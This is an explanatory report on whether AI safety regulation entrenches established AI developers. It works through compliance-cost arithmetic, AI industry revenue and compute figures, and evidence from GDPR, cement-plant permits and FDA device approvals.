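# Whether safety scrutiny entrenches established AI companies

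## How safety pressure can cost established firms and newcomers different amounts

Governments, courts, customers, journalists and campaigners press companies to make risky products safer. As a result, companies spend more on staff, tests and legal bills, face delays and lose sales. These burdens are rarely the same for every firm in a market. In artificial intelligence, where a few companies train the most capable models, people disagree about whether safety pressure helps established firms or the newcomers trying to catch up.

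Some critics say that safety rules shut newcomers out. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, warned in September 2026 that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI were promoting risked leaving AI to an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. Critics often cite the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines. In 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline), according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026).

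The other side argues that scrutiny falls mainly on the famous firms and that careless newcomers gain from it. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has raised a similar concern about itself. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that when the company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic (2026) put the worry more sharply in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework, released in February. It wrote that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

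A licensing rule may hold back a newcomer in the same year that a lawsuit drains money from its larger rival. Whether safety scrutiny entrenches established companies therefore depends largely on how much each pressure costs each kind of firm.

### The market, and what it costs to join

An incumbent is a firm already established in a market. In AI, the main incumbents are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An entrant is a firm that has recently entered the market or is trying to. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, though each law sets its own cutoff. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that others can run and modify it.

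Anthropic and OpenAI lead in revenue. OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, no higher than two months earlier, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, has passed it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's annual rate of revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Google is gaining share with its new Neon model, and Amazon released its first open model in the first days of December. The ranking by computing power is different. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, thinks OpenAI may have been narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, with Meta, Anthropic and Elon Musk's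 SpaceXAI making up the rest of the top five. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue even though it almost certainly had much less computing power at the end of 2025.

Many of the challengers are Chinese and much smaller. Six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI investment at 15–20% of the American level. Several of these developers publish their models' weights, which spreads a model quickly but costs its developer much of the income. 张's *国内"AI六小龙"营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* describes one such release. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, put a model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, in late August 2026 and published the weights at the same time. Within three weeks, 26 rival hosts were selling access to it, eight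 of them at lower prices. Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%, while total use of the model rose.

Entering the AI market was expensive even before regulators took an interest, partly because many of the costs are fixed, meaning they stay the same however much a firm sells. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) describes AI as combining large fixed costs of development with low variable costs, the costs of serving each additional user. Serving users still costs something, because answering queries uses up chips and electricity. Rhodium estimates reported in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) put Anthropic's gross margin at about 65%, so roughly 35 cents of each dollar of sales goes on providing the service. Even so, fixed costs matter most when a firm decides whether to enter.

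Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, puts the most expensive single training run up to July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went into the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Developers also have to pay salaries, and Epoch AI's earlier work on training costs found that research staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing a model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion up front.

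A follower can enter the market for far less. Denain and Wu estimate that a year of research computing cost MiniMax $141 million and Z.ai $216 million, in periods that ended in 2025. MiniMax rented all of its capacity. Followers save on experiments because they can see what worked for the leaders, and some train on the leaders' outputs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. If imitation saves that much, a follower should put a larger share of its computing into final training runs. MiniMax did, at about 23%, but Z.ai's 12% was close to OpenAI's share, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question. Still, entering some way behind the leaders costs roughly a few hundred million dollars, compared with billions to compete at the front.

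### The arithmetic of the relative burden

Safety pressure costs a firm, for each unit it sells,

s = F/q + v + r

where F is the fixed compliance cost, such as writing a safety plan or setting up an audit; q is the firm's output; v is the variable compliance cost, such as screening each request for misuse; and r is the expected loss per unit from lawsuits and damaged reputation. The relative burden is the entrant's s minus the incumbent's. A positive value favours the incumbent. The difference matters more for competition than the level, because a cost that lands equally on every unit in the market mostly shows up in the price that all customers pay.

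In this invented example, one unit is $100 worth of AI service. The incumbent sells 500 million units a year, or $50 billion, which is about OpenAI's size. The entrant sells 10 million units, or $1 billion. By 张's figures, DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese developers, each earn about that much. Each firm in the example faces a fixed compliance cost of $20 million and a variable cost of $1 per unit. Few people sue the entrant or write about it.

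| Dollars per $100 of sales | Entrant | Incumbent, quiet year | Incumbent, after a wave of lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost, F/q | 2.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Variable cost, v | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected losses, r | 0.10 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Total, s | 3.10 | 1.54 | 4.04 |
| Relative burden | | +1.56 | −0.94 |

In the quiet year, the incumbent has an advantage of $1.56 on every $100 of sales. When its expected losses rise to $3.00 per unit, or $1.5 billion a year, the entrant has the advantage instead, even though the rule and its compliance cost have not changed. The advantage shifts to the entrant once the incumbent's expected losses exceed $2.06 per unit.

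In practice, F can differ between firms, since a law may exempt small firms or a large firm may have more products to document. Output can also be a poor measure of the revenue available to cover F. By an estimate that 张 cites, DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models, because other companies host them. A developer in that position has to recover its fixed compliance cost from a small share of the spending on its models.

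The term r is the hardest to estimate. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Anthropic also said a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. When no insurer will quote a price for the worst outcomes, any figure for expected loss is partly a guess, and for that reason alone two careful analysts could disagree about the sign of the relative burden.

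### When a burden becomes entrenchment

Entrenchment is a lasting fall in the chance that entrants displace incumbents or force them to hold down prices and improve their products. A positive relative burden leads to entrenchment only if it lasts and is large compared with the costs of entry that exist anyway.

How much a fixed cost burdens a newcomer depends on the newcomer's size. The hypothetical $20 million is 0.4% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, so it would matter little to a newcomer with enough money to compete at the frontier from the start. It is about 14% of what MiniMax spent. The burden also depends on profit margins. 凤凰网 puts MiniMax's gross margin at about 18%, so a fixed cost equal to 2% of sales would take about 11% of its gross profit. The same cost would take about 3% of gross profit at a firm with Anthropic's 65% margin.

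A fixed cost shrinks per unit as a firm grows, and successful AI firms grow very fast. Zhipu's annualized revenue rose from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August. A $20 million bill would have been 27% of the first figure and a little over 1% of the second. A fixed cost therefore does the most harm early, especially before the first sale, when q is zero and investors must cover all of it. Some firms never get past that stage, and they barely show up in the statistics.

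A barrier to entry, in the broad sense, is anything that keeps newcomers out while established firms earn good profits. Some economists use the term only for costs that newcomers bear and established firms never did. An annual audit that every firm must pass is a barrier only in the broad sense. A test that applies to new products but exempts old ones is a barrier in both senses, and a newcomer's growth does not reduce the disadvantage as it would with the audit.

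Researchers could test for entrenchment by tracking entry and exit, market shares, margins, and how far the best firms lead the rest, but each measure can mislead. Counting entrants gives Amazon the same weight as a start-up with ten employees. Market shares can stay concentrated while the leaders change places. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $105 billion in August 2026, but You and Bye show that one of them came from far behind to pass the other in under two years.

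If incumbents are safe from competition, they can raise prices, and their margins should rise. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Neither result is what we would expect from a company safe from competition, though a company may accept losses now to be hard to dislodge later.

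The number of months between the leading firms' models and the best from anyone else reflects competitive pressure that revenue doesn't. A cheap open-weight model slightly behind the frontier can limit what the leaders charge even if its developer earns almost nothing from it.

None of these measures isolates the effect of safety pressure. The tenfold rise in the price of the largest training run since 2023 would reduce the number of competing firms even without a safety law. To isolate the effect of a safety rule, an analyst has to compare firms that the rule covers with similar firms that it does not, or estimate in some other way what would have happened without it.

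### Competition, motive and safety

Arguments about AI rules often mix up how a rule affects competition, why firms support it, and whether it makes anyone safer. These are separate questions with different evidence.

Motive gets most of the attention. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the big AI companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then endorsed SB 53, a far weaker one that took effect in 2026. This pattern has more than one possible explanation. A company trying to burden its rivals might be expected to prefer the stricter bill, unless that bill threatened the company more than it threatened them. Even if the critics are right about the motive, the relative burden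 of SB 53 still depends on F, q, v and r. A rule can cost newcomers very little or ruin them, whether its sponsor is selfish or sincere. Interest is also a poor guide to the positions people take, as Lonsdale's case shows. He warns about an oligopoly that he stands to profit from, since he holds a stake in Anthropic.

Claims about safety need separate evidence from claims about competition. A rule that keeps out a careless firm reduces competition but may well prevent harm, whereas the public loses both competition and a careful developer if the firm kept out was a careful one. Anthropic's statement about pausing alone claims that the careful firm would fall behind and that the world would be less safe as a result. The first claim could be true without the second, for instance if customers went to firms that were just as careful. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as a refusal to slow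 down on its own, since it would bring in outside evaluators but wants the rest of its pacing plans to bind the whole industry. The $131 billion that Anthropic has on hand is relevant to whether it could afford a pause, but whether a pause by one company would make anyone safer depends on what its rivals did in the meantime.

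## How fixed compliance costs weigh on smaller firms

A safety law often creates much the same work for a company with ten thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. Someone has to read the law, write the safety plan, run the tests, keep the records and deal with the auditor. A company that doubles its sales rarely needs twice as many people to do this work, an advantage economists call economies of scale in compliance.

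Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $10 million a year, about the cost of employing 20 specialists at $500,000 each. The table compares that cost with the revenue of three invented firms and shows it as a share of their gross profit at margins of 65% (about Anthropic's) and 18% (about MiniMax's).

| Annual revenue | $10 million as a share of revenue | Share of gross profit, 65% margin | Share of gross profit, 18% margin |
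|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.3% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 2.6% | 9.3% |
| $50 million | 20% | 31% | 111% |

A fixed compliance cost would barely affect the largest firm, but it would exceed the gross profit of the smallest, which has thin margins and would have to ask its investors for the money.

Few compliance costs are completely fixed. If the total cost is proportional to q^b, where q is output, the cost per unit is proportional to q^(b−1), which falls as output grows whenever b is less than 1. Suppose b = 0.5, so that the cost rises with the square root of sales. A firm with $20 billion in revenue sells 400 times as much as a firm with $50 million, so it would pay 20 times as much for compliance. If the smaller firm pays $10 million, or 20% of its revenue, the larger firm pays $200 million, or 1%. The smaller firm's share is then 20 times the larger firm's, compared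 with 400 times if the cost were completely fixed. The gap disappears only when b reaches 1, as with a fee on every request.

### Evidence across American industries

Companies do not usually report what they spend on compliance, so economists have to infer it. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated it from employees' job tasks. They rated 19,636 tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then applied the ratings to government data on occupations and wages at about 1.2 million American workplaces between 2002 and 2014. The average firm spent between 1.34% and 3.33% of its wage bill on compliance. The higher figure uses a broad definition that includes tax work.

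The share of wages that firms spent on compliance rose with size up to about 500 employees, then declined. At the peak, it was about 47% greater than at the smallest firms and 18% greater than at the largest. These figures imply that the largest firms spent a share about a quarter greater than the smallest did, the opposite of what the $10 million example would predict.

Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rising part of the curve to exemptions, since many federal rules spare small businesses. Above 500 employees, economies of scale bring the curve down. Large firms hire more specialists who can handle compliance for the whole company, while smaller firms spread the work among people with other jobs. The researchers also checked whether inspectors are more lenient with small firms and found no evidence that this shaped the curve.

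An AI start-up with a few hundred employees could be in the worst position, too big for the exemptions and too small to spread the cost. The study probably understates the burden on newcomers because it covers the running costs of existing firms. It does not separate out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, and it cannot count founders who gave up after looking at the rules.

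*Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) uses federal agencies' estimates of what each new rule would cost. Singla used software to extract these estimates from regulatory documents published between 1970 and 2018, covering environmental, workplace-safety and similar rules. By this measure, an average small firm faced costs of $9,093 per employee, 73% more than the $5,246 at a large firm.

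Singla compared small and large firms in the same industry, state and year. When regulatory costs doubled, employment fell by about 1.5% at small firms and rose by about 1.4% at large ones. The gap was widest between the smallest and largest firms, with employment at firms with one to four employees falling 7.7% relative to firms with 1,000 or more. Rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no effect on concentration, which makes it less likely that some other trend in the regulated industries was responsible.

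From results like these, Singla estimates that regulation explains 31–37% of the rise in American companies' market power. This is a much bolder claim than the comparison of firms, because the calculation multiplies an estimated effect by several decades of growth in regulatory costs. It therefore assumes that the effect stayed the same while costs grew enormously.

The two studies disagree about the smallest firms, probably because they measure different things. Trebbi and colleagues count what firms pay their own staff for compliance work, plus equipment in one version, and estimate $289 billion for 2014. Singla counts what agencies expected firms to spend, and finds that the annual total rose by nearly $1 trillion between 1970 and 2018. If a small workshop ignores a rule, the full expected cost of complying still counts toward Singla's total but not Trebbi's.

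New establishments fell from 13.7% of all American business establishments in 1980 to 11.7% just before the recession that began in late 2007. If compliance costs were keeping newcomers out on a large scale, entry should have fallen most where regulation grew most. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018) tested this in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, using a database that counts binding words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules and estimates which industries each passage affects. They found no significant relationship between regulation and the decline. Start-ups had become rarer in both heavily and lightly regulated industries. The result held when they allowed for delayed effects and for rules that affect an industry through its suppliers.

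Word counts are a crude measure of regulatory burden, because one "must" may take a firm an afternoon to satisfy while another may require a new factory. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that maintains the word-count database, has compared Goldschlag and Tabarrok's result with a study that did find that regulation affected the number of new firms, with a stronger effect for small firms. The statistical evidence on entry is therefore mixed, even among studies of similar questions.

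Still, Singla's findings and those of Goldschlag and Tabarrok could both be largely right. Regulation may move some sales from small firms to large ones without being the main reason Americans start fewer companies. The size of the cost also matters. Goldschlag and Tabarrok point out that starting a simple firm in the Dominican Republic cost 460% of the country's annual output per person, compared with 0.5% in the United States. Results from countries where starting a firm is that expensive are weak evidence about countries where it is cheap.

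### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, is a closer precedent for AI rules. It took effect on 25 May 2018 and covers software companies of every size, including foreign ones that serve people in the EU. Companies must limit the personal data they collect, have a legal basis such as consent for using it, secure it and report breaches. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

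Websites rely on outside vendors for services such as advertising, audience statistics and video, and many of these vendors handle visitors' personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used during 2018, visiting each site repeatedly through a connection that appeared to come from France. Within a week of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) taking effect, the sites had dropped many of their vendors and had mostly kept the biggest ones.

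| Change from before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of vendors, all types | −15% | Back to earlier level |
| Market concentration, all types | +17% | Back to earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Market concentration, advertising | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Overall, then, the shift lasted about seven months. It lasted longer in advertising, which European regulators were watching most closely.

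The law may have done lasting harm to competition despite the rebound. Websites had been adding vendors for over a decade, so even after returning to the May 2018 level, they may have been using fewer than they would have without the law. Enforcement was also weak. Regulators imposed no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise visitors. Some websites may have dropped vendors out of caution and taken them back when no fines followed, so stricter enforcement could have made the concentration last.

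*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed a broader set of more than 110,000 websites for a year before the law and six months after it. Every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively less, so its share of advertising and analytics rose. The less popular websites changed their behaviour most, which suggests that the law burdened small organisations more. Six months is too short to show how long Google kept its gains.

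The $10 million example doesn't fully explain Google's gain. Google could spread its compliance costs over more sales than a small rival could, but it gained because its customers, the websites, chose to keep it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may favour large vendors because they offer better products or seem less likely to cause legal trouble. A small vendor could therefore have lost the business even after paying all its compliance costs. Something similar could happen in AI if a bank or hospital, worried about its own liability, bought only from developers it had heard of.

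The law's effect on apps was much larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between July 2016 and October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%.

Their model of a developer's decision explains why entry and exit can respond differently. Before the law, a developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds the development cost, C₀. The law raises that cost to C₁ and lowers revenue by Δ, for instance because advertisers pay less when they know less about users. The developer now launches the app only if its expected revenue before that loss exceeds C₁ + Δ. If an app cost $10,000 to develop, and the law added $2,000 in costs and took away $3,000 in revenue, then apps that would have earned between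 $10,000 and $15,000 would no longer be worth launching. For an app already on sale, the developer has spent C₀, so the app is worth keeping if its remaining revenue covers the cost of making it comply.

Developers are poor at predicting which apps will succeed, so higher compliance costs also keep out some that would have done well. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell by nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the law would reduce consumers' benefit from apps by 32%. That figure comes from their model of the market, since their data end 17 months after the law took effect.

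They also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. Administrative burden was a problem for 85%, and 36% said they did not know enough about the law's details. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Developers who had left the business could not answer, so these figures may be too low.

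The app study gives the strongest evidence that a digital rule can deter entry, but it does not show how much of the decline came from fixed compliance costs. Some of it may have come from lost advertising revenue, which hurts large apps as well as small ones. The study also measures new apps rather than new companies, so the decline may mean that fewer competitors entered or that the same developers each launched fewer products.

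The EU wanted some of these changes. The law is meant to reduce the collection of personal data, and a website that drops a vendor usually shares less of it. Peukert and colleagues found a sustained fall in the use of other companies' cookies, even though websites' overall use of outside services soon began growing again. Apps also asked for less private information, though Janßen and colleagues note that this partly continued an earlier trend. But the EU did not intend the law to raise Google's market share or halve the supply of new apps.

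### What AI laws cost a developer

Estimates of what AI laws cost are scarce, and they vary partly because they describe different companies. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats two figures for the EU's AI Act, up to €400,000 to bring a system into compliance and up to 17% on top of development costs. Both date from the 2021 debate over the draft law. If both applied to the same project, it would cost about €2.4 million to develop. Training a frontier model costs at least forty times as much, so the figures are more useful for thinking about a small company that builds, say, software for screening job applicants.

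The 2021 estimates also leave out the duties on general-purpose models, which the EU added later and which took effect for new models in August 2025. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), developers must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. They can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice that the EU published in July 2025.

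Writing a copyright policy and working out what the law means cost about the same whether a model has a thousand users or a billion. It is still unclear which machine-readable signals, beyond the standard file that websites use to turn away automated visitors, count as a copyright holder's refusal to let developers train on a work, so each developer may have to pay lawyers to consider the same question. Even so, if compliance cost €4 million, a deliberately high guess that is ten times the old ceiling, it would add only around 1% to the cost of a training run worth several hundred million.

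A more recent estimate covers New York's RAISE Act. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked leading language models to read the 2025 bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their first-year estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, roughly the work of one full-time employee.

AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* describes how economists made the official cost estimate for a California rule that applies to companies subject to the state's privacy law. They assumed 120 hours of work per company in the first year, at an average wage of $56.40 an hour, with lawyers at $100.61. At those wages, the hours in the New York estimate would cost between about $60,000 and $283,000. If outside lawyers did all of the work at $500 an hour, the upper end would be $1.4 million.

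These are small sums for a frontier developer. The 2025 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Poised to Enact First-of-Its-Kind AI Safety Law*. For a model at that minimum, $283,000 would add less than 0.3% to the cost, and the lawyers' $1.4 million would add 1.4%. The largest training runs cost several times more, so the share would be smaller. The $283,000 estimate is unreliable because language models guessed it from the bill's text, but it would have to be too low by a factor of 35 for compliance to cost $10 million.

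The same estimate is a rough guide to California's SB 53, because New York amended its law in 2026 to bring it closer to California's. Under SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework. They must review it at least once a year, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The National Law Review adds that they must update it within 30 days of a material change, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

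A company can reuse much of its compliance work. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, Morrison Foerster advises developers to check whether their existing frameworks meet New York's requirements. Complying with a second, similar law may therefore cost much less than complying with the first. Anthropic had a voluntary framework before SB 53 existed, so it would have spent some of the money anyway. A newcomer without a framework would have to write one from scratch.

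None of these estimates includes the full cost of the safety work that a framework may promise, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or protecting them from theft. How much of that work a law causes depends on whether anyone checks that it is done. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says SB 53 lets companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their claims. If the checking is weak, a company can save money by doing the paperwork and neglecting the safety work.

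In an example from Burnat and Davidson's *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), an AI supplier with captive customers and no independent audits meets the visible requirements but takes 0.23 units of real precaution, when 0.60 would be best for society. With independent audits and customers who can switch more easily, it takes 0.60. Its spending on precautions rises almost sevenfold, because the model assumes each extra precaution costs more than the last. Effective enforcement could therefore make a cheap disclosure law expensive, and the expense would weigh most on small developers if the cost of those precautions did not depend on sales.

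### Where the mechanism weakens

Fixed compliance costs deter fewer entrants where entry is already expensive. Developers launched about 200,000 apps a quarter in 2016 and 2017. Many of these apps presumably earned very little, so a compliance cost of a few thousand dollars could decide whether one was worth launching. Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen serious contenders, and each spends far more than that every hour. The higher estimate of New York compliance costs, $283,000, would be 0.2% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on a year of research computing.

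There are so few contenders that losing even one would matter more than losing one app developer among thousands. But a compliance bill equal to 0.2% of one budget item would drive out only a company that was already very close to giving up. A $10 million bill, 7% of the same item, would be a more plausible deterrent.

Compliance costs are much more likely to matter for companies that build products on top of other firms' models, since these companies, like app developers, can start with little money. If the old €400,000 ceiling is even roughly right, a start-up with €2 million in sales would spend 20% of its revenue on making one system comply with the AI Act, the same share as the smallest firm in the $10 million example. The law could then protect established sellers of hiring or medical software from new competitors while doing almost nothing to protect OpenAI from Anthropic.

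The handicap also shrinks when duties grow with risk. Suppose each new frontier model needs $1 million of testing. An incumbent with $20 billion in revenue that releases ten models a year pays $10 million, or 0.05% of its revenue. An entrant with $50 million in revenue and one model pays $1 million, or 2%. As a share of revenue, the entrant's burden is still 40 times heavier, but it would have been 400 times heavier if both had paid $10 million. Small companies benefit less when their risk comes from a single very dangerous model, since they would then rightly need as much testing as a large company.

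Small firms can also buy compliance as a service. A specialist firm can learn the law once and serve hundreds of customers, which turns much of a fixed cost into a fee. Johnson and colleagues found that the use of privacy-compliance vendors more than doubled after the GDPR took effect, yet websites that adopted such tools accounted for less than 2% of the later recovery in overall vendor use. Older surveys cited by Trebbi and colleagues suggest that outside advisers received only 2.8% of compliance spending in American finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, so most firms apparently did the work themselves.

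AI may reduce the burden of fixed compliance costs on smaller firms. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) proposes automating much of the work of complying with AI laws. Software that drafted a safety framework or checked it against several states' laws would save money for large and small companies, but the saving would be a much bigger share of a small company's revenue.

A small firm that outsources compliance work may still be responsible for how it is done. Peukert and colleagues explain that a website that hires another company to process personal data can still be liable under the GDPR for what that company does with it. This gives a cautious buyer a reason to pay more for a large, familiar provider, so a small firm's attempt to save on compliance can send business to an established company.

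## How approval requirements protect products already on the market

A developer that only has to report on its safety work can sell a model as soon as it is ready. If it needs government permission first, it has to pay for tests and keep paying salaries while it waits, with nothing to sell. Meanwhile, a competitor whose product is already on the market keeps earning revenue.

Suppose an incumbent and an entrant each finish a new model that would earn $10 million a month in gross profit. The incumbent also has an older model that earns $8 million a month, which the new one would replace. Preparing the safety documents would cost either firm $2 million, and a review would take six months.

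| Cost in millions of dollars | Entrant | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | 2 | 2 |
| Approval for new models only | 62 | 14 |
| Approval for old and new models alike | 62 | 62 |

When only new models need approval, the entrant loses six months of profit, while the incumbent loses only the extra $2 million a month that its new model would have brought in. The incumbent may lose even less, because it can charge more for its old model while the entrant is kept out. If the old model also had to come off the market until it passed, the incumbent would lose as much as the entrant.

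Grandfathering means exempting products or plants that existed before a rule took effect. In this example, it accounts for the whole $48 million gap between the two firms. The entrant also has to persuade investors to pay for six more months of salaries before anyone knows whether the regulator will approve its product.

### Old plants and new ones

Lawmakers often have sensible reasons to exempt what already exists. Fitting a filter while building a factory usually costs less than adding one later, and owners who built under the old rules can fairly object when the rules change. American clean-air law, for example, set stricter standards for new power plants and factories than for those already running. But Robert Stavins, an environmental economist at Harvard, argued in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006) that such rules slow the replacement of old plants and can even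 make pollution worse for a time.

Suppose an old plant makes a ton of cement for $65, and a cleaner new plant could make it for $60, including the cost of construction. If pollution controls add $10 a ton at the new plant only, its cost rises to $70, so nobody builds it and the old plant keeps running and polluting.

Owners of old plants can lose their exemption by rebuilding. Under New Source Review, an American programme from 1977, a firm needs a costly permit before it builds a new plant or substantially modifies an old one. This can make repairing old equipment cheaper than replacing it.

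### Cement after 1990

Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, estimated how a new certification requirement affected competition among American cement makers. Cement is heavy and cheap, so most of it travels less than 200 miles. A typical regional market has about four firms, so one new plant can change prices across the region.

The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required every heavily polluting plant to get an operating permit, which cost $5–10 million by industry estimates. A new plant also had to pass an environmental certification that added another $5–10 million to the cost of building it. The government took 12 years to issue the final emission limits, so the amendments hardly changed the cost of running an existing plant.

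Nobody publishes the full cost of entering the cement business, so Ryan inferred it from what firms did. If firms stop building in markets that look as profitable as before, the cost of entry has probably gone up. Ryan used two decades of data on plants, prices and capacity to estimate how firms decided to build, expand or close, then simulated the same market twice, once with entry costs from before 1990 and once with entry costs from after.

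The average cost of entry rose by 22%, from about $183 million to $223 million. Firms entered 15 times in the 1980s data and four times after the amendments. In a simulated market that started with two established firms, four firms competed 40% less often under the higher entry cost. Prices rose by $1.44 a ton, about 2%, and customers lost about $63 million in present value. The largest established firm gained $33 million, and would still have been $23 million better off after paying $10 million for its own operating permit.

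Ryan also simulated a market that started with no firms. Producers there lost $11 million because they all had to pay the higher cost of entry.

The estimated rise of about $40 million is several times what industry sources said certification would cost. Delay and the risk of refusal may explain part of the difference. Some of it may be unrelated to the law, since Ryan compares one decade with the next and has only 19 entries. The $33 million gain is also imprecise, with a standard error of $19 million. But industry-wide figures support the main finding. Between 1992 and 1998, American cement consumption rose by 36% and imports more than quadrupled, while domestic capacity grew by only 3%. New Source Review applied both before and after 1990, so it cannot explain why entry fell after that year.

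Ryan estimates that cement buyers and producers across the country together lost at least $810 million. That estimate excludes the benefits of cleaner air, which may well have been larger.

### Medical devices and drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices by risk. The maker of a Class III device, the riskiest kind, generally needs clinical evidence to get approval. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most Class I devices need no approval. In a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young companies, FDA-related costs averaged $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II.

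The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower class, as it did with soft contact lenses in 1994. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared device types that moved with similar types that did not. After 12 types moved from Class III to Class II, the number of firms submitting devices for the first time rose by 600%, from about one per decade for each type to about seven. Established device makers moved into these markets too, but the increase was larger among newcomers. Submissions rose by about 850% for the firms with the least FDA experience, compared with 50% for those with the most. The inexperienced firms started from a low base, which inflates their percentage, but the direction is what we would expect if approval requirements had been keeping newcomers out.

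Moving devices from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect on entry. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%, and the prices of outpatient procedures using the devices fell by 32%.

Lighter regulation did not clearly make the devices more dangerous. Rogers found no statistically significant rise in serious harm after moves from Class III to Class II, though the preferred estimate suggests more hospitalisations. After moves from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61–71%. Rogers thinks this happened because manufacturers lost a legal defence along with their FDA clearance, so they had more to fear from lawsuits.

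The safety result is a poor guide to AI. The FDA reclassified device types that it considered relatively safe, and many had been in use for decades. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II adds risk unless the type has been around for about 30 years, and frontier language models are far newer. The finding about entry probably applies better to AI, because any young company has trouble paying for a long wait.

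Approval can also favour followers over the firm that goes first. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, a study of approvals from 1977 to 2007, Stern (2017) found that the first device of a new type spent 34% longer in the approval process than later ones, a difference of 7.2 months. That implies waits of about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for a follower. An earlier summary of the study compares the pioneer with the first follower in each category. Stern estimates that a delay of this length costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

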